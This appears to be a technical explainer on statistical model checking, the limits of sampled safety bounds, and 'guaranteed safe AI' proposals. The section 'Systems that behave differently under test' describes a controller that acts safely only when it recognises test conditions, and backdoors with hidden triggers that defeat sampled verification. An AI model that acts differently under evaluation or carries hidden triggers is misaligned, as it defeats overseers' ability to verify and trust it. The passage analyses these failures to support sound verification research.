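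The proof helps most with averages. Running time has no maximum, so a sample alone gives no upper bound on its mean. The tail bound shows that the steps after the first 1,000 add less than one ten-millionth of a step to the expected running time. The analyst can therefore apply the methods for bounded outcomes to the running time capped at 1,000 steps, then add this small amount. The same approach works for a loss if the loss per step has a known maximum.

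Not every proof of termination gives a useful cut-off. At a = 0.5, the program also stops with probability 1, but the probability that it is still running after t steps falls only like 0.8/√t. It takes about 640 billion steps to reach one in a million. The expected running time is infinite, so any average the analyst calculates from runs with a cut-off depends on the cut-off she chose.

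## Models with uncertain parameters or unresolved choices

An analyst may know the robot's rate of sensor errors only roughly, or may not know when an operator will press a button. She then has a family of models, each with its own failure probability p, and has to decide which models a bound should cover.

### A failure probability for each parameter value

A parameter is a number in the model that the analyst does not know exactly. In the three-state robot chain, let a be the probability of moving from "clear" to "near" and m the probability of moving from "near" to "collision". The probability of a collision within three steps is

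a × m × (2 − a)

This is 0.0019 for a = 0.1 and m = 0.01, as before, and 0.0038 if m is really 0.02. In *Smoothed Model Checking for Uncertain Continuous Time Markov Chains*, Luca Bortolussi, Dimitrios Milios and Guido Sanguinetti call a function like this the satisfaction function. It gives the probability of a property, here a collision, for every parameter value.

Chi, Liu and colleagues point out in *PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models* (2026) that for larger models the exact function is a ratio of polynomials that may have exponentially many terms. Simulation only estimates the function's value at the parameter values the analyst tries.

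### Smoothed model checking

Simulating each parameter value separately wastes runs if neighbouring values have almost the same p. Bortolussi, Milios and Sanguinetti prove that the satisfaction function is smooth, meaning it has derivatives of every order. Their result applies to properties with a time limit and to continuous-time Markov chains whose transition rates depend smoothly on the parameters and polynomially on the state.

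The parameters affect a run's probability but not whether the run satisfies the property. That probability is a product of smooth functions of the parameters. Summing over all runs preserves the smoothness because the derivatives grow only polynomially with the number of transitions, while the probability of very many transitions within the time limit shrinks much faster.

Smoothed model checking uses this result to pool runs from different parameter values. It starts from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves in which the heights at any finite set of points have a joint normal distribution. In the usual version, the heights at x and x′ have correlation

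e^(−(x − x′)²/λ²)

With a length scale λ of 1, this is 0.99 for points 0.1 apart and 0.02 for points 2 apart. The method converts the heights into probabilities between 0 and 1 and uses the number of successes at each simulated parameter value to update the distribution. A few runs at 2.0 therefore also narrow down the probability at 2.1. The method produces an estimated curve with a 95% credible band.

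The simplest test estimated the probability that fewer than four random arrivals occur in one unit of time. The arrival rate was unknown but lay between 0.5 and 5, and the method simulated the process at 46 rates, 0.1 apart. This probability has an exact formula, so the estimates could be checked against it. The table gives averages over 20 repetitions.

| Runs per rate | Runs per rate for the same accuracy without pooling | True values outside the 95% band |
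|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 11% |
| 5 | 20 | 6.3% |
| 10 | 34 | 4.8% |

In an epidemic model with two unknown rates, the procedure took 1.5 seconds with ten runs at each of 256 parameter values, while plain simulation took 13 minutes with 5,000 runs at each. The two sets of estimates differed by 3.7% on average. This comparison overstates the speedup, because the error from 5,000 runs is far smaller than 3.7%. If the 3.7% is an absolute difference, one or two hundred plain runs per value would have given similar accuracy, and the speedup would be a factor of ten or twenty, not 500.

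### Why the credible band is not a sound bound

Like the Bayesian interval for a single p, the band has its stated coverage on average over curves drawn from the prior, not for every curve. The prior also uses the same length scale everywhere. The method underestimates the satisfaction function in one corner of the epidemic model's parameter range, where the function changes very steeply. Only 4.7% of the reference values lay outside the band, so this error was not apparent from the overall count.

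The smoothness theorem does not prevent such errors, because it puts no limit on the slope. A smooth function can climb from one in a hundred million to one in a hundred between two simulated parameter values. When p is tiny, ten runs per value will also almost never contain a failure, so the band comes almost entirely from the prior.

Later work has sped up the original calculation, which takes time proportional to the cube of the number of parameter values. *Active and sparse methods in smoothed model checking* (2021) uses sparse approximations, which replace the data with a smaller set of representative points. In *Scalable Stochastic Parametric Verification with Stochastic Variational Smoothed Model Checking* (2022), Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues fit the curve on small batches of data, which graphics processors can handle in parallel. Their version can also use a Bayesian neural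 network in place of the Gaussian process.

Bortolussi and colleagues also correct the band with conformal prediction. In its basic form, this technique compares the predictions with simulation results at parameter values kept out of the fit, and widens the band until it contains, say, 95% of those results. The band then has about a 95% chance of containing the result at a new parameter value from the same distribution, even if the prior is poor. But this chance is an average over parameter values, so the band can still be wrong throughout a small region.

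### The average, most values, or the worst case

A safety decision usually needs a single number, not a curve. Suppose that the robot's camera has a 1% chance of being faulty. With a faulty camera, p is 0.01 per run, and with a good one it is one in a hundred million. The analyst can summarise this in three ways:

- The average failure probability is 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00000001, or about one in ten thousand.
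- For 99% of cameras, p is one in a hundred million.
- In the worst case, p is 0.01.

The right choice depends on the decision. If 1,000 robots each complete one run, the expected number of collisions is 0.1. If camera faults are independent, there will rarely be more than one collision. If the cameras come from one production batch and are either all faulty or all good, there is a 1% chance of about ten collisions, and otherwise there will almost certainly be none. The average is the same in both situations, so the operator cannot use it to detect the risk of a bad batch.

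The average is the easiest of the three to estimate. If the analyst draws a new parameter value before every run, each run fails with the average probability, independently of the others, so every method for a single p applies.

She needs to draw new parameter values for each run. If she instead simulates 100 cameras 10,000 times each, there is a 37% chance that none of them is faulty. In that case she will probably see no failure in a million runs, and the rule of three would give an upper bound of three in a million. The true probability is 33 times that. The bound is wrong because the rule of three assumes independent runs, and runs that share a camera are not independent.

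### Conditioning the model on data

The 1% chance of a faulty camera is an assumption that the analyst can update with data. In a probabilistic program, she does this by adding a statement that some observation occurred, such as "this robot has completed 200 runs and collided in exactly one". The conditioned program describes only the executions that agree with the observation.

The simplest way to simulate the conditioned model is rejection sampling. The simulator executes the whole program, including the 200 past runs, and discards the execution if the simulated record differs from the real one. The remaining executions are independent draws from the conditioned model, so the analyst can apply Clopper–Pearson or any other sound bound to them.

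The average number of executions the simulator runs for each one it keeps is one divided by the probability of the data. The real robot had exactly one collision in 200 runs, which has probability 0.27 if the camera is faulty and two in a million if it is good. The prior probability of a faulty camera is 1%, so the data have an overall probability of 0.0027, and the simulator keeps about one execution in 370. Nearly all of these have a faulty camera, so the failure probability of the next run is about 0.01. If the real robot had completed its 200 runs without a collision, the simulator would keep 99% of executions, and the probability of a faulty camera would fall from 1% to 0.14%.

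This factor multiplies the number of runs the bound requires. If the simulator keeps one execution in 370, three million kept runs take 1.1 billion executions. Longer records are even less probable. A log of 100 yes-or-no readings, with both answers equally likely each time, has a probability of about one in 10^30.

Any exact measurement on a continuous scale has probability zero, so a simulator that keeps only executions matching it would reject them all. The analyst can instead weight executions by how well they fit the data, or use a Markov chain that moves between plausible executions. In either case, the runs are no longer both independent and equally weighted, as the simple sound intervals require.

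### A bound for most parameter values

To cover 99% of the parameter distribution, the analyst can draw N parameter values at random, determine p for each, and report the largest. This is the simplest case of the scenario approach. Consider the 1% of parameter values with the highest failure probabilities. If the sample includes at least one of them, the largest p in the sample is at least as high as p for the other 99%, and the report is correct. It can be wrong only if all N values miss that 1%, which has probability 0.99^N. For 99% confidence, this must be at most 0.01:

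N ≥ ln(0.01) / ln(0.99) = 458.2

So 459 values are enough, however many parameters the model has and whatever shape the satisfaction function takes.

Chi and colleagues use a more general formula. If a fit with m adjustable numbers has to hold for all but a share ε of the parameter distribution, with confidence 1 − η, it is enough to sample

(2/ε) × (ln(1/η) + m)

parameter values. For a constant bound they set m = 2, and the formula asks for 1,322 values where the direct calculation gives 459. In return, it also covers polynomials fitted to the satisfaction function. Their example is a cloud service that tries to recover failed requests and has two unknown probabilities. With ε and η at 5%, a linear fit to 280 sampled values came with a margin of error of 0.090, and a quadratic fit to 400 values with 0.034. Margins of this size are too wide for rare failures.

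In the same example, sampling 200 parameter values gave an upper bound of 0.856 on the probability of recovery. The true maximum is 0.859, so the bound was too low for a few parameter values. It is allowed to be too low for up to 5% of them.

### Adding the sampling error at each value

For these figures, Chi and colleagues calculated the probability exactly at each sampled parameter value. For models whose inner workings are hidden, they describe how to use simulation instead. Simulated estimates can be too low, so the analyst has to replace each one with an upper confidence bound and divide the error probability.

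Suppose she allots half of her 1% error probability to the choice of parameter values, which raises the number of values to 528, and divides the other half equally among the 528 bounds. All the bounds then hold at once with the required confidence. To show that p is below one in a million at each value, she needs 11.6 million failure-free runs per value, or 6.1 billion in total.

She can reduce the number of runs because her report is correct if the bound holds for one sampled value from the worst 1%, such as the first one drawn. The parameter draws alone determine which value that is, regardless of the results of the runs. Its bound can therefore use the whole 0.5% error probability, so 5.3 million runs per value are enough, or 2.8 billion in total.

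Bounding the average of p can take even less computation. If 460 million runs, each with a fresh parameter value, contain no failure, the average is at most one in a hundred million with 99% confidence. At most 1% of the parameter values can then have p above one in a million, since a larger share would push the average above that bound.

This shortcut fails when a few values are very bad. If one camera in a thousand is faulty, the average failure probability is one in a hundred thousand, and the 460 million runs will contain thousands of failures. A sample of 528 cameras has a 59% chance of including no faulty cameras. In that case the analyst will report a failure probability of at most about two in a million for 99% of cameras, which is true but does not cover the faulty ones.

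### Proofs for the worst case

Sampling parameter values at random cannot by itself bound the worst case, which may lie in a region too small for any sample to hit. The analyst also has to prove something about the satisfaction function, such as that it rises with every parameter. This is easy for the three-state chain, where the function is a × m × (2 − a). If a is at most 0.2 and m at most 0.02, the worst case is 0.0072, at the two upper limits. For a larger model whose satisfaction function also rises with every parameter, a batch of runs at the upper limits would give an upper bound for all parameter values.

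A limit on the slope of the function also helps, because it restricts how high p can rise between the sampled values. Chi and colleagues search for the highest value with DIRECT, an algorithm that repeatedly divides the parameter range into smaller boxes. DIRECT can run without being given a limit on the slope, but their guarantee on its result depends on one.

Other methods cover whole regions of parameter values without sampling. *Verification of Parametric Markov Automata under Time-bounded Reachability* (2026) replaces the unknown parameters with open choices in a game and checks the game exhaustively. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (2026) makes the parameter values part of the model's state and proves that this does not change the answer. A proof that covers all states therefore also covers all parameter values.

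### Importance sampling with uncertain transition probabilities

An interval Markov chain gives a range for each transition probability instead of a single number. Such ranges arise when an analyst estimates the probabilities from records of a real system, and they can be very wide for rare transitions. With 10,000 observations and an error probability of one in 100,000, Okamoto's bound gives a margin of error of 0.025, 250 times a transition probability of 0.0001. If the transition occurred once in those observations, the upper end of the Clopper–Pearson interval would be about 0.0015.

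In importance sampling, errors in the transition probabilities carry over into the weights. Jegourel, Wang and Sun (2019), in *Importance Sampling of Interval Markov Chains*, use a chain in which the first dangerous step has probability 0.0001 and a failure then follows with probability 0.05, so the true failure probability p is 5.0 in a million. If an analyst estimates the two probabilities as 0.0003 and 0.0498, the ideal proposal for the estimated chain gives every run a weight of 14.9 in a million. The resulting confidence interval has zero width and lies at about three times the true value, and more runs will not change it.

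Their method simulates one batch of runs from one proposal and records how often each failing run took each transition. The estimate then becomes a formula in the unknown transition probabilities. For each failing run, it multiplies together the factors

(a/b)^k

where a is the unknown probability of a transition, b its probability under the proposal, and k the number of times the run took it. The estimate is the sum of these products over the failing runs, divided by the total number of runs.

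A random search then looks within the ranges for the chains that give the smallest and largest estimates. It stops after 1,000 consecutive candidates without improvement. The final interval extends from the lower confidence limit at the smallest estimate to the upper confidence limit at the largest. The table shows how often the 95% intervals contained the true p in 100 repetitions. The intervals shown are averages, and all values of p are in millionths.

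| Model | True p | Interval from the estimated chain | Contains p | Interval over all chains | Contains p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-state example | 5.0 | 14.9 to 14.9 | 0% | 2.5 to 27 | 100% |
| Repair system, 125 states | 0.118 | 0.110 to 0.117 | 27% | 0.103 to 0.122 | 75% |

The new intervals are much better, but 75% is well short of 95%, and Jegourel and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is not yet fully valid. The random search can stop before it reaches the extremes. In the four-state example, the largest possible p is 27.7 in a million, slightly above the average upper end of the intervals. The confidence limits also rely on the normal approximation, and the formula omits any route to failure that the proposal never produces.

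### Strategies for open choices

In a Markov decision process, each strategy (a rule that settles all the open choices) has its own p. Safety analysis usually requires the highest p under any strategy, which PRISM's uniformly random choices do not give. Listing the strategies is infeasible, since a thousand states with two options each allow 2^1000 of them.

*Scalable Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (Legay, Sedwards and Traonouez, 2013) describes a way to simulate a strategy without storing its choices. Each strategy has an identifying integer. Whenever a run reaches an open choice, the simulator hashes this integer together with the current state and uses the result to pick an option. A hash function returns a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input, so the strategy always makes the same choice in the same state, and only the integer has to be stored.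 If the simulator hashes the whole history of the run instead of only the current state, the choices can depend on that history too.

An analyst who tests many strategies and reports the highest estimate repeats the mistake of the company that shows only its best designs. With an error probability of 1% for each of 300 strategies, the chance that at least one estimate is wrong can be as high as 95%. The strategies have separate runs, so their errors are independent, and Legay and colleagues give each of M strategies an error probability of

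1 − (1 − δ)^(1/M)

For an absolute error of 0.01 at 99% confidence, Okamoto's bound requires 26,492 runs for a single strategy, about 61,000 for each of 1,000 strategies, and about 95,500 for each of a million.

Dividing δ equally among the strategies is simpler and works even when the errors are not independent. With 1,000 strategies, it adds only 25 runs to each. D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling*, therefore divide δ this way. They use half of the runs to find promising strategies, then evaluate those with fresh runs, because a strategy chosen for its good results was probably lucky in those runs.

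### Why the worst strategy found gives only a lower bound

No sampled strategy has a higher p than the worst case, so a corrected lower confidence limit for the worst strategy found is also a lower confidence limit for the worst case. Sampling gives no matching upper limit, because it may miss a worse strategy.

Suppose the robot collides only if the operator makes one particular choice in each of 20 states with two options. About one strategy in a million does this, so a sample of 10,000 strategies has a 1% chance of including one. The scenario bound does not help here, because a sample of 459 strategies covers 99% of all strategies, but an operator or an attacker does not pick a strategy at random. Legay and colleagues describe confidence in having found the best or worst strategy as an open problem.

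How close sampling comes to the true extreme depends on the model. Legay and colleagues looked for the lowest probability that six tourists meet within a time limit, in a model with 5 × 10^16 states. For two time limits, they estimated 0.496 where the true value is 0.5, and 0.745 where it is 0.75. D'Argenio and colleagues looked for the best trade-offs between several goals, using fewer than 10,000 strategies per experiment. On a small treasure-hunting model, the results were within a factor of 1.02 to 1.34 of the optimum, depending on the settings. On a 36,000-state model of carrying breakable bottles, the results were off by a factor of 10 to 32.

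The methods that Kueffner and colleagues compared give upper and lower bounds for the best or worst strategy, but they store statistics for the states and actions they visit, so their memory use can grow with the size of the model.

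## Whether sampled bounds count as guarantees of AI safety

"Guaranteed safe AI" is a family of proposals for AI systems that come with a quantitative safety guarantee, not just a record of passed tests. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines it by three components. The world model mathematically describes how the AI system affects its surroundings. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier establishes how well the system meets the specification, relative to the world model.

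Under the definition, the specification should encode the risks that society accepts. The verifier must supply a proof certificate, a probabilistic bound, an asymptotic guarantee or something comparable. The world model must cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, overstate the danger.

For the robot, the world model is the simulated floor with its janitor, the specification is "no collision within 1,000 steps", and the verifier is a program that counts collisions and computes a Clopper–Pearson bound. That bound meets the literal definition. But Dalrymple and colleagues also rank verifiers, and their ranking is stricter than the definition.

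### The verifier scale

| Level | What the verifier provides |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Test templates with randomly chosen details |
| 4 | An automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
| 6 | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
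| 8 | Level 7, with a formula for how much remains uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | A sound bound, which the true failure probability does not exceed |
| 10 | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Dalrymple and colleagues ask for level 8, 9 or 10 where strong guarantees are necessary. The level descriptions do not include an error probability δ, so placing sampled bounds on the scale takes some interpretation.

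A 95% Clopper–Pearson bound does not meet level 9 as worded, because up to 5% of batches may give a false bound. Statisticians call such a procedure sound because it is right often enough, but level 9 requires the reported value itself to be right. The bound does serve the purpose of level 8, which is to know after a finite time how much risk remains, though it measures that risk by probability rather than by number of states. Three million clean runs visit a negligible share of a model with 10^24 states, yet they limit the total probability of all failures to about one in a million, with 95% confidence. That probability is more useful for a safety decision than the share of states visited.

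| Sampled result | What holds after finitely many runs | Closest level |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson, Okamoto, confidence sequences | The bound is true with probability at least 1 − δ | 8 |
| Importance sampling with a proved maximum weight | The same | 8 |
| Bayesian credible interval | The stated coverage, averaged over the prior | 8 if the prior is right, otherwise 6 |
| Normal interval, usual intervals for importance sampling and splitting | Nothing certain | 6 |
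| Worst of many sampled strategies | A lower bound on the worst case | 6 at best |

Levels 6 and 7 are asymptotic guarantees, which the definition allows. An analyst could therefore call a system guaranteed safe based on a normal interval, even though the verifier would be below the level that Dalrymple and colleagues ask for.

### A formal definition without a coverage requirement

An appendix restates the definition mathematically. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model, where a policy is the rule the AI system uses to choose its actions. The verifier is an algorithm that "computes or estimates" this number and returns a set of possible values. The system qualifies if the result is within permissible limits.

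The definition allows sampling because the verifier may use random numbers, but it does not require the returned set to contain the true value with any particular probability. The normal interval would therefore qualify as a verifier, even though it shrinks to the single point 0 after 1,000 runs without a failure. Requiring coverage of at least 1 − δ for every policy and world model would fix this.

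A footnote covers verifiers that run indefinitely and become more accurate over time. It requires each set to lie inside every later one, so the sets could only grow. This is probably a misprint for the reverse inclusion. A confidence sequence meets the reversed condition if the analyst intersects each new interval with all the earlier ones. The intersection contains the failure probability p whenever all the intervals do, so the error probability is still at most δ.

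The appendix poses a harder problem for sampling because it lets the world model return a set of probability distributions for each step instead of a single one. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people this way, listing what they might do but not how likely each behaviour is. The verifier must then check every behaviour on the list. A simulator can try some of them, but as with sampled strategies, the worst one it finds does not limit how bad the untried ones could be.

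### The case for sampled bounds, and three objections

The main argument for counting sampled bounds as guarantees is that they work on systems that nobody can analyse. The statistical method stays the same if a large neural network replaces the robot's controller, and the number of runs needed does not depend on the size of the model. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that formal verification is often hard even for relatively simple programs.

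Sampled bounds can also be checked, though less easily than proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that checking a proof is much easier than finding one and takes only a few hundred lines of code. An auditor who does not trust a developer's simulations has to repeat them, and three million runs of one second each take 35 days on one processor. The developer could also simulate many batches and publish only one without failures. The auditor can prevent this by choosing the random numbers after the developer has handed over the controller.

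One objection is that the bound may be false. But lowering the error probability δ from 5% to one in a billion takes only about seven times as many runs without a failure. Proofs can also fail in practice. Dalrymple and colleagues mention formally verified systems that attackers compromised by exploiting physical weaknesses in the hardware.

Sampling also cannot rule out a failure it has never produced. The zero-failure bound limits the combined probability of all such failures, including those nobody has thought of, as long as the model can produce them. But only a proof can show that the probability is zero. If society tolerates a risk of at most one in a trillion, plain simulation needs three trillion runs without a failure. Rare-event methods can soundly reduce that number only with a proof about where failures lie.

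The third objection is that no sampling method gives a useful upper bound on average harm when harm has no upper limit. The definition avoids this problem by excluding unbounded measures from specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues give a different reason for the exclusion. They say an AI system must be able to satisfy its specification completely, so that it is under no pressure to optimise further.

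Because of this exclusion, whoever writes the specification has to account for severity. Dalrymple and colleagues mention the societal risk curve, which sets a permitted yearly frequency for accidents of each size. An analyst can check the curve at ten sizes by giving each a tenth of δ. At 95% confidence overall, this takes about 1.8 times as many clean runs as checking the strictest limit alone.

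### Failing in use after a clean test

Dalrymple and colleagues describe a self-driving car that covers a million miles without the test driver intervening, and conclude that its failure rate is "probably" below one in a million miles. The zero-failure bound gives that conclusion only 63% confidence. At 95% confidence, the upper limit is three failures per million miles.

The people who will use a system may care less about p than about whether it will fail them. Suppose that a controller passes if it has no failure in n test runs, and then completes up to M runs in use. Its chance of passing and then failing at least once is

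(1 − p)^n × (1 − (1 − p)^M)

This probability is small if p is tiny, because the controller rarely fails in use, and also if p is large, because it rarely passes the test. The worst case lies in between. If q = (1 − p)^n and r = M/n, the probability is q(1 − q^r), which is largest when q^r = 1/(r + 1). The table follows from this derivation, which assumes only that all runs are independent and that use resembles the test.

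| Runs in use | Highest chance of passing and then failing | Value of p at which this happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37/n | 1/n |
| n/10 | 3.5% | 0.95/n |
| n | 25% | 0.69/n |
| 10n | 72% | 0.24/n |
| 100n | 95% | 0.05/n |

A fleet of 1,000 robots that each complete 1,000 runs a year makes a million runs a year. If the controller must first complete three million test runs without a collision, the chance that it passes and then causes a collision within the first year is at most 11%. Lowering that limit to 1% requires about 37 million collision-free test runs, or 37 for each run the fleet makes that year.

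These figures hold for every p and need no confidence level, but they do not give the chance that a controller that has passed will fail. In the earlier example of the company with 1,000 designs, each of the 45 or so that passed has a 96% chance of failing within its next 1,000 runs. The chance that a given design passes and then fails is only 4.3%, because few designs pass.

### Errors in the world model

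Adding runs reduces sampling error but not error in the world model. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a joint statement of research priorities, distinguishes verification (checking whether a system meets its specification) from validation (checking whether the specification and the finished system meet people's needs). More simulated runs help only with verification.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for the effect of model error. Suppose that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A policy that provably meets its specification for n steps in the model (n now counts steps, not runs) then meets it in the real world with probability at least

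(1 − ε)^n

If the analyst has a sampled upper bound u instead of a proof, the real failure probability is at most u + 1 − (1 − ε)^n, or about u + nε, because a real run can fail only if the matching simulated run fails or the model errs at some step.

With 1,000 steps and ε of one in a million, model error adds about one in a thousand to the risk, which is 1,000 times the limit the analyst established with three million clean runs. To bring the added risk down to one in a million, she has to show that ε is below one in a billion. Even if every model error were visible when it happened, this would take three billion real steps without an error, or 95 years at one step per second.

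Three million real runs of 1,000 steps also total three billion steps, and if none ended in a collision, they would bound p without a model. For a single controller, the model therefore saves no real-world testing unless the analyst knows more about where the model can go wrong. The model becomes worthwhile when the same records can be used to verify many controllers.

Records from one controller may not apply to another, though. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, gives the example of a warehouse robot that trained in the main corridor and then discovers a shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the robot has never encountered the forklifts there. Delgrange argues that existing methods for verifying during training assume an accurate model of the dangers, require fully known dynamics or do not scale, and that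 such assumptions fail in open-ended settings. Delgrange proposes continually comparing the model with reality and marking rarely visited routes as uncertified.

The environment can also react to the system. Dalrymple and colleagues note that people may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they get used to them. They recommend monitoring the model's assumptions during use and having a backup controller take over if those assumptions fail. They also suggest approving a system only for a limited period, which keeps n small.

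A more general criticism of formal guarantees is that the world is too complex for any sufficiently accurate model. Dalrymple and colleagues have three replies:

- The model can include its own uncertainty, and the guarantee then becomes weaker accordingly.
- An AI system that can carry out complicated dangerous plans needs a predictable world, and in such a world accurate models are possible.
- Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit.

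The second reply applies better to deliberate plans than to accidents, since a robot can run someone over without predicting anything well. It also shows only that an accurate model can exist, not that people could build or audit one. The third reply is a good reason to prefer an explicit model to an implicit one, but it does not make ε small.

### Bounding harm over many theories

One way to include uncertainty is to keep many candidate models. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors start with a prior over theories of the world and update it as observations arrive. They then bound the probability of harm under the true theory without knowing which theory that is.

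The proof uses Ville's inequality, like the proof for confidence sequences. If the observations come from the true theory, the expected value of 1 divided by that theory's posterior weight never rises. This quantity starts at 1/w, where w is the theory's prior weight, so the probability that it ever exceeds 1/(δw) is at most δ. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior weight never falls below δw.

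The analyst can then ignore every theory whose weight is below δw. The true theory is almost certainly among the rest, so the real probability of harm is at most the highest probability that any of them gives. With w = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, the remaining theories are those with a weight of at least 1 in 20,000. If even one of them gives an action a harm probability of 1, the bound for that action is 1.

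This bound applies to the real world, unlike a bound from simulated runs, but it requires that the true theory is on the list and that the analyst knows a lower limit on its prior weight. If no theory on the list includes forklifts, the guarantee fails. The analyst must also search for the most alarming remaining theory, and random sampling can miss it, just as sampling parameter values can miss the worst one.

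### Choosing and certifying with the same runs

It is a mistake to certify a controller with the same simulator runs used to train it, because training may have adapted the controller to the janitor's movements in those runs. The certificate needs fresh runs that the developer has not used to make any choices.

Even with fresh runs for each version, a developer who keeps trying can pass by chance. If the developer tests 20 versions at 95% confidence, each with p slightly above the limit, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. To limit this risk, the regulator can give the i-th attempt a share 6/(π²i²) of the total error probability δ, as in a confidence sequence with planned looks. For a limit of one in a million and δ = 0.05, the 20th attempt then needs 9.5 million clean runs instead of 3 million.

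Neither remedy helps when the controller benefits from an error in the world model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Safe World Models* that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. A search over thousands of policies is therefore likely to find the forklift shortcut because the model is wrong about it. Fresh runs from the same model contain the same error, so they confirm the choice. Wang, Zhang and colleagues add that the value of a simulated evaluation depends on whether the evaluator is sufficiently independent of the system and whether the simulation covers the conditions in which the system will operate.

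### Systems that behave differently under test

Dalrymple and colleagues also consider deceptive alignment, in which an AI system subverts an evaluation by recognising features that occur only in tests. Suppose that the simulated camera images never show dust on the lens, and that the controller drives carefully only when there is no dust. Three million simulated runs will finish without a failure and the bound will be correct for the model, but the real failure probability p could have any value.

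The per-step formula covers this case if ε includes errors in what the system observes. If the real and simulated distributions of the next observation differ by at most ε for every event, any test based on that observation gives a particular result with probabilities that differ by at most ε between the two. If a controller can reliably recognise the simulator from one image, ε is close to 1 for that step and the formula guarantees almost nothing. The analyst therefore needs evidence that the simulated images are almost indistinguishable from real ones, as well as evidence that the simulated janitor moves realistically.

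Hidden triggers are a similar problem. Dalrymple and colleagues cite work on backdoors that are cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger. If the trigger is a particular string of 128 bits, a random input of that length matches it with a probability of about one in 3 × 10^38. A sampled bound on p would be correct for random inputs but useless against an attacker who knows the string. The world model would have to include the attacker's input as an open choice, and sampling cannot give an upper bound on p across all the inputs the attacker could choose.

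### A compositional checker for driving

Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues (2026) combine a world model, a specification and a verdict based on sampling in a checker for a neural driving controller. In *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications*, they describe traffic scenarios in Scenic, a probabilistic language, and simulate them in the driving simulator MetaDrive. Dalrymple and colleagues had named Scenic as one way to write world models for self-driving cars.

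The checker saves time by simulating short road segments separately: a straight road, an intersection, a roundabout and a curve. It then calculates the result for a longer route, such as a straight road followed by an intersection, without simulating the route:

1. A small automaton tracks what the specification needs to remember. For "no more than one near-stop", it counts near-stops. The straight-road runs give the probability of each count at the end of the road.
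2. The checker takes the separate intersection runs and continues the count from each possible value.
3. It weights each intersection run by how likely its starting state is after the straight road, relative to how often the separate simulation started there.

The weights are those of importance sampling, but the checker has to estimate both densities from the runs with a smoothing method that is accurate only in the limit. The calculation also assumes that the controller reacts only to the current state, and that the states at the end of one segment overlap with those at the start of the next. The result is an estimate without a confidence interval, and the method is at best a level 6 verifier on the scale.

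Pomalapally and colleagues compared the checker with direct simulation on seven routes and four specifications. They used 1,000 runs per route for direct simulation and 1,000 per segment for the checker. The table shows some of the estimated probabilities of satisfying the specification. "Tollgate" forbids driving slowly for more than three steps in a row, and "sustained" requires a large steering input for three steps in a row.

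| Specification and route | Direct simulation | Checker |
|---|---|---|
| Tollgate, straight road then intersection | 0.675 | 0.707 |
| Tollgate, curve, intersection, straight road, intersection, curve | 0.382 | 0.382 |
| Sustained, straight road then the other three in random order | 0.310 | 0.426 |

With 1,000 runs, the 95% margin of a direct estimate is at most 0.032. The two methods differ by more than that in 15 of the 28 cases. The checker also has sampling error, which may explain many of these gaps, but the last gap in the table is eight times the standard error of the direct estimate. Pomalapally and colleagues attribute that gap to poor overlap between the segments' states.

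In another experiment, each method ran for 15 minutes. The checker produced 14.6 times as many runs on average, and its estimates were closer to their reference values, with a mean deviation of 0.029 against 0.039. However, each method's reference was its own estimate from the first experiment, so the comparison measures how quickly each method settles, not whether the checker settles on the right value. When both methods had the same total computing time per route, the deviations were almost equal, at 0.038 and 0.039. The checker's advantage comes from reusing the same segment runs for many routes.

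The controller often broke most of these specifications because it was not trained to meet them. The experiment therefore does not test the method on rare failures, where an error of 0.03 would be far larger than p.

### ARIA's programme in 2026

The UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds research on such guarantees through Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple launched. In April 2025 the programme's plans still included methods close to statistical model checking. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), one of nine funded teams was to use PRISM and probabilistic models to give quantitative guarantees for AI systems that manage business processes.

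Nora Ammann now directs the programme, and Dalrymple has become its technical advisor, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. The original plan was to demonstrate AI under mathematical guarantees and so build consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifying "gatekeeper". In the programme thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann considers timely international consensus on this less likely. Because AI has advanced faster than expected, the programme has also moved £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to tools for formal modelling and proof. Its first applications are in cybersecurity, and it ends in late 2027.

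The new thesis still allows probabilistic specifications, such as an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. It lists mathematical certificates as evidence, but not confidence bounds from simulation. One kind of certificate is the supermartingale, a function of the state whose expected value never rises, like the function c^x in the earlier proof that a program stops. Ammann wants AI systems to search for such functions and a small trusted program to check them, because checking takes far less work than finding them.
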